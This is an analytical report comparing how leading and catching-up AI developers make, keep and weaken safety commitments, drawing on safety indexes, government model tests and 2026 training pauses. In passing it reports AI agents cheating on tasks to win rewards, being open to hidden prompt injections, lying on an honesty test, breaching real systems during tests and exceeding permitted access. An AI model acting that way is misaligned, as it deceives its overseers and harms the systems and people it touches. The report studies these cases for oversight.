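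A Chinese company has good reason to distrust Amodei's version of pacing, because it would face restrictions without getting the chance to catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader lets its rival catch up. Amodei wants American companies to slow down without giving up the American lead, so he proposes to hold China back at the same time.

The New Indian Express raises a related objection, based on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four scenarios, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but not if it has fewer chips. On that view, telling Beijing about dangerous incidents would do more for pacing than export controls, but Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing that information. His plan could still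 work if the controls kept China so far behind that sprinting was hopeless.

### What the companies signed

The signed commitments are mostly about checks. The broadest are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, to test whether its models came close to that level, and to explain how it would keep them below it. If it could not keep a model below that level, it promised not to develop or release it. Each company also promised to publish a safety framework containing these rules before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

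The three leaders signed, and so did four followers: Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, so in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) warns against assuming that the others were not interested.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Zhipu seems to have been among them, because Singer counts sixteen of the seventeen as new to such promises. Much of the text resembles the Seoul commitments, and some of it is identical. The companies promised to test their models by attacking them as an adversary would, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal structures responsible for safety.

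The two sets of commitments differ mainly on red lines, which are levels of danger that a developer promises not to cross. The Seoul commitments centre on them, while the Chinese companies' commitments focus more on protecting data and critical infrastructure. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government was relying on AI for economic growth.

The Chinese commitments may still matter more than a typical industry pledge. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, led the effort. Its working groups drafted recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Chinese regulators later built on this work in rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A promise made through the alliance may therefore be an early sign of what the law will require, whatever the companies intend.

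On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei regards it as support for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Meta signed two weeks after Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are consistent because he objected to a common pace, not to outside checks.

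### Who has published a framework?

The table compares the ten developers on three of these measures. The third column uses METR's list of published safety frameworks.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul, May 2024 | Published framework, December 2025 | Signed the White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes (Google) |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
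| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | No |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |

Mistral and Z.ai both promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but neither was on METR's list ten months after that deadline. Meta and xAI were also behind the leaders but did publish frameworks, so being behind does not by itself prevent a company from writing one.

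Like METR's list, the table divides the developers more by country than by whether they are leading or catching up. The last column exaggerates the contrast between countries, because the accord was between an American president and American companies. The framework column is also almost a year old, and Z.ai or another Chinese company may have published a framework since.

### Dangers, stopping and verification

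The Seoul commitments let each company decide which severe risks its framework would cover, and a company without a framework has not made that choice publicly. Both sets of commitments also reflect how their signatories do business. The Seoul signatories, most of whose leading companies kept their best models closed, promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft. The Chinese companies, many of which publish their weights, promised appropriate safety measures for open-source projects. That promise addresses a danger that protection against theft does not, but the word "appropriate" lets the companies decide how much to do.

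The followers Mistral and Z.ai agreed in Seoul, as did the leaders Anthropic and OpenAI, that as a last resort they would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI has published its thresholds, so outsiders can at least ask whether a model has crossed one. If a company has not published any, outsiders cannot tell when its promise applies. None of the Seoul signatories promised to stop if a rival or an independent evaluator thought it should.

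Leaders and followers differ most clearly on who may verify these promises. In Seoul, companies agreed only to explain how outsiders take part in their assessments, if they do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised evaluators employee-like access, and Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by November. Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators and says Meta already uses them in several areas, but this is a looser standard because Meta can choose the areas.

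Verification across borders would be much harder. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new AI model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Inspectors would have to work inside both Chinese and American companies, and a government may see foreign inspectors as spies. A follower could still let in evaluators from its own country.

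## How do leaders and followers compare when outsiders check?

Leading AI developers do better than followers both when outsiders grade what developers publish and when outsiders test their models. The leaders' advantage is clearer in the grades than in the tests.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest set of grades comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine developers, including every one in the tables above except Moonshot. The experts included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Yi Zeng, the founding dean of an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Robert Trager, who helped write *Safety Not Guaranteed*, one of the race models described earlier.

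The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from documents the companies published, and the rest from benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. The experts gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. The table also shows the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

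| Developer | Position | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leader | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | Leader | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | Leader | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | Follower | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | Follower | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba | Follower | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | Follower | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | Follower | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
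| Mistral | Follower | Not graded | 0.33 | – |

All three leaders scored higher than every follower. Google DeepMind, the lowest-scoring leader, was 0.69 points ahead of Meta, the highest-scoring follower. That gap is slightly larger than the one between Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The leaders still got poor grades, and even Anthropic got only a C+. The reviewers found that no company had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had let a truly independent group review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The reviewers criticised all three leaders and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause.

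### Position or country?

The index scores differ more by position than by country, the reverse of the pattern in METR's list of safety frameworks. The leaders average 2.32, the three Chinese followers 0.74, and the other three followers (Meta, xAI and Mistral) 0.77. Both groups of followers are about 1.6 points behind the leaders but only 0.03 points apart. Although Meta and xAI are American, both scored closer to the Chinese companies than to the American leaders, and xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba.

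This near-tie depends on Mistral, which had the lowest score. Without it, the two American followers average 0.99, a quarter of a point more than the Chinese ones. Each group is so small that one unusual company can change the result, and even between the two American followers, Meta's score is twice xAI's. The scores suggest that whether a company leads or follows matters more than its country among these nine, but they don't rule out an effect of country. There is no Chinese leader to compare with the American ones.

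The two groups of followers reached similar totals in different ways. The next table averages the July grades in each domain. The averages are approximate because the institute published these grades as rounded letters, and an F counts as 0 even if the company narrowly missed a D-.

| Domain | What the reviewers graded | Leaders | Chinese followers | Other followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
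| Current harms | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, military use, and the response to incidents | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Safety frameworks | The published policy and who enforces it | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Governance and accountability | The company's legal duties and its protection of whistleblowers | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
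| Information sharing | Openness about models, risks and incidents, and the company's stance on regulation | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The Chinese followers did better than the other followers on current harms. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, not far below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI failed this domain after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors. Meta got a D-, and one reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury verdict against it.

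All three Chinese followers failed risk assessment because they had published little or nothing for the reviewers to assess. Neither they nor Mistral had a safety framework in June 2026, so Mistral and Z.ai were well over a year late in publishing the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

Chinese law probably explains part of this pattern. It requires companies to register their algorithms, assess the security of their AI services before launch and label AI-generated content, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. But no binding national rule explicitly covers the extreme risks of frontier AI, which are the main subject of Western safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. A follower's home country therefore seems to affect the kind of safety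 work it does more than the amount.

Among the six followers, more capable developers tended to score higher on safety. The safety index ranks them in the same order as Epoch AI's capability index did in May, except that Z.ai and Alibaba tied on capability. The match may be partly luck, because some of Epoch's scores were for older models and Artificial Analysis later ranked xAI above Z.ai. The pattern doesn't hold among the three leaders, where Anthropic had the best safety score but the lowest capability score, though only by a few points.

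The gap between leaders and followers has grown since December. The leaders' average score barely changed, while the average for the five followers included in both editions fell from 1.08 to 0.84. The institute added two indicators and replaced some of the panel between editions, so a change of a few hundredths of a point means little. Those revisions are less likely to explain the falls of more than half a point at xAI and DeepSeek.

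### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight promises to President Biden's White House in 2023 and 2024, including promises to test their models by attacking them, protect unreleased model weights and report what their models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these promises by the end of 2024.

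The research team turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements were caused by vague promises, such as the companies' promise to work on "protecting children", which didn't say how.

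The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, scored 69% on average. The eight that signed that September scored about 45%, and Apple, which signed in July 2024, scored 13%. The gap between the first two groups is weak evidence about followers, because the second group consisted mostly of companies that do not compete to build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce. The first group included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

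Comparing the leaders with Meta is more useful, because Meta was the only follower from the tables above that signed. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, for an average of 80%, while Meta scored 67%. That gap is much smaller than in the safety index, where Meta scored little more than half the leaders' average.

The scoring suited some businesses better than others. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those without models that generate either got the points automatically. They averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. Meta was one of the eleven, but its main models at the time were open, so it had fewer secret weights to protect. Others may have had good security but preferred not to describe it.

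A company can also earn points for publishing evidence of good work while doing badly overall. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, though they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The safety index's reviewers, who looked at harm as well as promises, marked Meta down for its record on children.

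Wang and colleagues adapted their method from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual ranking that began at Stanford. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Transparency makes safety easier to check, but a developer can score well on such a ranking by thoroughly describing a dangerous model.

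The study also cannot show whether the promises changed how the companies behaved. The first signatories may have scored well because the White House had asked them to promise things they already did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

### Tests of the models themselves

Outsiders can learn more by testing a model, especially when its developer has published no tests. DeepSeek documented no safety testing before it released the weights of V3.2 in December 2025. It may have tested the model privately, but outsiders had no results to check and could not tell which dangers it had considered.

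In July 2026, the British and American government evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack computer systems or write code that exploits software flaws. The test took place before Chinese developers began to reduce their models' hacking abilities that autumn.

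These results do not show that American models have better safeguards. The evaluators switched off the outer safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full abilities. To compare safeguards, they would have had to leave them on for every model and send each one the same requests.

The tests do compare capability, and Kimi K3 was well behind. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated network attack described earlier, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack. Even so, UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it access.

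A newer set of tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, compares more developers. The AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched it in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and keeps the test questions private.

One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the work. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Open models from Z.ai, Moonshot and the chipmaker Nvidia were among the worst. xAI's Grok 4.7, a closed model from a follower, cheated in 50.9% of runs.

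So far, these results resemble the safety index, except for Google's. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, more than Grok, while Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. That gap is larger than the one between Grok and GPT-6.2 Astra. A company's average grade can hide differences this large, so someone choosing a model needs to know how that particular model behaves.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on another benchmark, which measures resistance to prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them. Attackers succeeded against Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Attackers succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

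iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Part of this gap may come from how companies offer their models, since the maker of a closed model can surround it with filters that an open model lacks when someone downloads it. An organisation that runs an open model can add its own filters but may not bother. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter argues that anyone hosting an open model needs to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

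### Other explanations for the gap

The leaders may look safer partly because they disclose more. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor transparency, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A follower that tests carefully in private could therefore get the same grade as one that does not test at all. The grades by domain partly fit this explanation. The leaders outscore the Chinese followers by about 2 points on information sharing but by less than 1 point on current harms, where reviewers can look at how models behave and what harm they have done.

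The survey may add to this bias. Answering it counts as one of the 37 indicators, and the answers also provide evidence for others, such as how well a company protects whistleblowers. All three leaders answered in both editions. Meta answered only for the 2026 edition, and its score rose by 0.22 from 2025. xAI stopped answering after the 2025 edition, and its score fell by 0.52. Its largest falls were in governance and information sharing, which depend heavily on disclosure.

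Even so, the survey cannot explain all the changes in score. Z.ai answered it both times and DeepSeek neither time, yet their scores fell by 0.24 and 0.55 respectively. Meta had also published a fuller safety framework by the second edition, so its score would probably have improved somewhat without the survey.

The choice of reviewers could also have affected the grades. Several of them have warned publicly about extreme risks from AI, and may be harder on companies that dismiss those risks, as Mistral's leaders have done. But they criticized the leading developers too. One reviewer, David Krueger, called AI companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in comments that the Future of Life Institute published with the grades.

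Differences in money and staff probably explain some of the gap, especially in research. On existential safety, the leaders scored above the rest only because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Both are expensive, and a company with a small team may feel it cannot spare people from building its next model.

Cost is a weaker excuse for not publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, which the Future of Life Institute lists among the improvements companies could make with relatively modest effort. Large, profitable companies did not always get good grades either. Meta and Alibaba both scored far below Anthropic.

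Better practices also do not make the leaders less dangerous overall. The index grades how carefully a company behaves, not how much harm its models could do. If the safeguards failed on one of the American models that reached step 28.5 of the simulated attack, an attacker would gain more than they would from Kimi K3. A developer with a C+ could therefore create more danger than one with an F. But a leader can still repair a failed safeguard, because its best models are closed.

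Weaker models do not explain why Z.ai had no safety framework, at least where hacking is concerned. A company with a weaker model has less to test for, so it may reasonably put off writing a framework until its models become dangerous. But Z.ai's GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking exercises. Anthropic had published a framework before it released Opus 4.6, while Z.ai still had none in early June 2026, the month it released GLM-5.2.

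## Do safety commitments hold when competition tightens?

Following one company as its place in the race changes is a better test than a ranking, which compares companies that also differ in many other ways, such as their founders and home country. OpenAI and Anthropic have the longest records. Both have loosened their written promises, but in 2026 both also took precautions that slowed them down.

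### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In April 2018, OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, published a charter about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race without time for safety. It therefore promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

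This promise addresses the cause of racing more directly than a testing rule does. A company content to see a careful rival win has almost no enmity towards it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader facing no enmity can take every precaution without being overtaken.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced that any rival met the conditions. Anthropic ranked above it in September 2026 and had better safety grades, yet the two companies still compete for the same customers. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company can have the best current model without being close to AGI, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's values are compatible with its own. But to keep the promise now, OpenAI would have to give up far more than in 2018, when it had no large business.

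### Exceptions for careless rivals

The charter covers a careful rival that gets ahead. In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its Preparedness Framework for rivals that take fewer precautions. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk does not increase. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised to confirm that the danger had really changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

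The argument for such a rival clause is that blocking dangerous help in one model prevents less harm if criminals can already get the same help from another. But safeguards can weaken across the whole industry if companies follow this reasoning. One company relaxes its safeguards to just above those of its least careful rival, and the next company can then cite both to justify relaxing its own. A second dangerous model may also do extra harm if it is cheaper or easier to use than the first.

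The table compares the exceptions in five frameworks. Anthropic's entry comes from its July 2026 policy, and the entries for Meta and xAI come from METR's December 2025 comparison. Google DeepMind's entry comes from the February 2025 version of its framework, which it has since revised.

| Developer | What it promises | What could relax the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
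| OpenAI | To have sufficient safeguards before releasing a model above its High threshold, and during development above Critical | Another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | To apply safeguards when a model reaches a critical capability level | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols |
| Meta | To stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | The model does not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
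| xAI | To hold back a release under some conditions, but not to halt development | xAI describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize" |

Meta's exception is in its definition of danger, where it is easy to miss. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not "uniquely" enable it. xAI has less need for an exception because it never promised to halt development.

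Of the five companies, only Anthropic makes its promise depend on its own position in the AI race. No company appears to have used a clause about rivals yet, so nobody knows how strictly the companies would interpret one.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic promised more in an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), from May 2025, which it described as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If Anthropic could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

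Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to stop. Anthropic now separates the steps it will take regardless of its rivals from the steps it recommends to the whole industry. In the July 2026 version, it writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations for the industry differ most for models that can automate AI research. A model reaches this level if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that attackers, even those backed by a leading state, would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model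 or stealing its weights. Anthropic could keep its own commitments without meeting this recommendation. It promises to fund ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical development work, test its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended) and publish a risk report that an outside expert reviews.

Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a model at this level, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay for as long as it needs to contain the risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until it can match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford, Anthropic promises to make a significant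 effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These rules leave out a close race against a careless rival, when competition puts the most pressure on safety. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the rules do not cover, but does not promise to. The first situation may also be rare. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has not said how many months count as a significant lead.

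#### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and those that paused would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a prediction. Anthropic changed the rule before it had been forced to stop, and acknowledged in the new policy that the situation "has not yet arisen".

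*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a danger threshold could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, called this "an enormous amount of pressure", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. He did not believe it had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

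Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's models were getting close to the thresholds. On 10 February, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would have liked. This supports both Karnofsky's account of the pressure and the view among critics that Anthropic dropped the promise as it became likely to matter.

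The new policy leaves Anthropic with an incentive to misjudge. Anthropic still decides when a model reaches the highest level, and it now also has to judge the size of its own lead. If a delay became expensive, it would have a reason to conclude that its rivals were close behind.

#### Had the promise ever been firm?

Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily believe Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other developers did not, and says Anthropic is responsible for that impression. A critic commented on the post that the policy had read as unconditional, so making it conditional was a "massive" change.

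Karnofsky is right that the old policy was never fully unconditional. Its footnote made an exception if a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but otherwise Anthropic had to stop. Under the new policy, it has to delay only in the two situations described above, so the critic is right that the change was large. Gallagher notes that two outsiders, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

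Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic responded to SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it, so Anthropic's detailed promises stayed voluntary and its legally binding ones were vague. The law also caps fines at $1 million per violation.

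Earlier revisions had also made the policy easier to comply with. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing. In May 2025, it reduced the range of insiders its security had to protect against. Other changes made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

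Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. It therefore made its firmest promise as a follower and withdrew it after joining the leaders. If position alone determined what companies promised, the opposite should have happened. A promise to stop at a dangerous level of capability restricts a company little while its models are far from that level, but restricts it more as they improve.

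### Other companies' pledges

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or cancelled pledges to pause unilaterally near certain red lines, which the reviewers called "moving goalposts". This finding does not show that catching-up developers were more reliable, because a company like DeepSeek, which never made such a pledge, had none to weaken.

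A company can also leave its framework unchanged but break it or interpret it generously. Gallagher describes three cases that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, found in 2025 and 2026.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording of its commitment was ambiguous and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that it could not reliably measure that ability. Two outside critics, one a former OpenAI employee, concluded that the wording was clear.

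Google had promised new evaluations after any material improvement in performance. In February 2026, it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the evaluation of the older model still applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests Deep Think had already been running on a new model.

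xAI's case needs the least interpretation because its limit was a number. In August 2025, xAI said that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher responds that a model that carries out tasks on its own may be more dangerous than one that only answers questions.

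By the Midas Project's reading, both leaders and followers released products that their own rules did not allow. xAI exceeded its own published limit, while the disputes with OpenAI and Google are about what their rules required. xAI's breach is therefore clearer, but three cases are too few to show that followers break their promises more often than leaders.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In the same year that the reviewers criticised the weaker pledges, several companies held back work they could have sold or used to improve their next models.

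| Developer | What it held back | Trigger | Length and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra had critical hacking skills | Two weeks; OpenAI then resumed |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | On hold until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training got limited internet access in September | 11 days; OpenAI now keeps such training offline |
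| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned for October; still held back in mid-November |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside hacking tests | Breaches of real systems by its models during tests | Several weeks |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident; Anthropic wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |
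| Meta | A Muse model | Concerns about safety and security | Several months, according to Zuckerberg |

#### OpenAI

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, but it may also learn to cheat to get the reward. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company needed the two-week pause to secure its research systems and monitor more of its models' activity. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause. On 18 August, many other projects that involved Astra or hacking were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

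Some of the burdens will last much longer than the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI's framework seems to have had a real effect. OpenAI had promised extra safeguards during development for any model above its Critical threshold, and it tightened its controls on 7 August, when it decided that Astra might be above that threshold. *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with stronger safeguards. OpenAI kept its promise, though by then it had restarted its largest run and was ready to sell the model.

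OpenAI had already strengthened its controls before the September pause, which lasted 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited it as an example of a model the company was holding back. By December, Gray Swan had tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had probably moved on to a successor instead of repairing and releasing the original.

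#### Anthropic

Anthropic reported its summer pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its later decision to delay pretraining its next frontier Claude model until January is more unusual because no incident forced it. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to safety projects. It kept selling its current products.

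Nothing in Anthropic's policy appears to have required this delay. The company had given up its obligation to pause, but it was still free to pause and chose to do so. An outsider reading the policy would have expected less caution than Anthropic showed in November, while one reading the 2023 version would have expected more commitment than it showed in February.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, raises the strongest doubts about the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, and the share price rose by about 7% that morning. The post concedes that funds had to buy the shares that day for another reason, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

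The blog also gives a reason to believe the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors about it in the document it filed before selling shares, where a false statement could have legal consequences. It had warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

Anthropic probably lost more from an earlier delay. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Amodei is not a neutral judge of that loss, but four months is a long time when the best open models trail by about half a year.

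### Do leaders spend their lead on safety?

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay could use up about a quarter of a half-year lead over the best open models. OpenAI's two general training pauses lasted 25 days in total. But a pause does not always delay the next model by as long, because researchers can prepare data, fix software and run smaller experiments in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos in November, and OpenAI still had one of the two best models on the September index.

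Holding back a release may slow research even less, because the company can keep using the model internally. Anthropic has begun to address this by waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, with an exemption for safety work. This is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

OpenAI also had motives other than general caution for its pauses. Its agents had attacked another company, so it needed to repair its systems to avoid further damage, lawsuits and regulation. This case fits Zuckerberg's claim that companies have their own reasons to slow down fairly well, but it fits the argument for acting before an accident less well, since OpenAI paused after one.

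Greater danger explains the timing of the pauses better than a longer lead does. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just learned that their models could break into real systems. If a longer lead makes developers more cautious, the close race should have made both companies less willing to stop, since they were almost level in September. It probably helped that they slowed down within weeks of each other, so neither lost much ground. None of the pauses lasted long enough to show what either company would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

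Both companies have also begun to keep their September promises to let in independent evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

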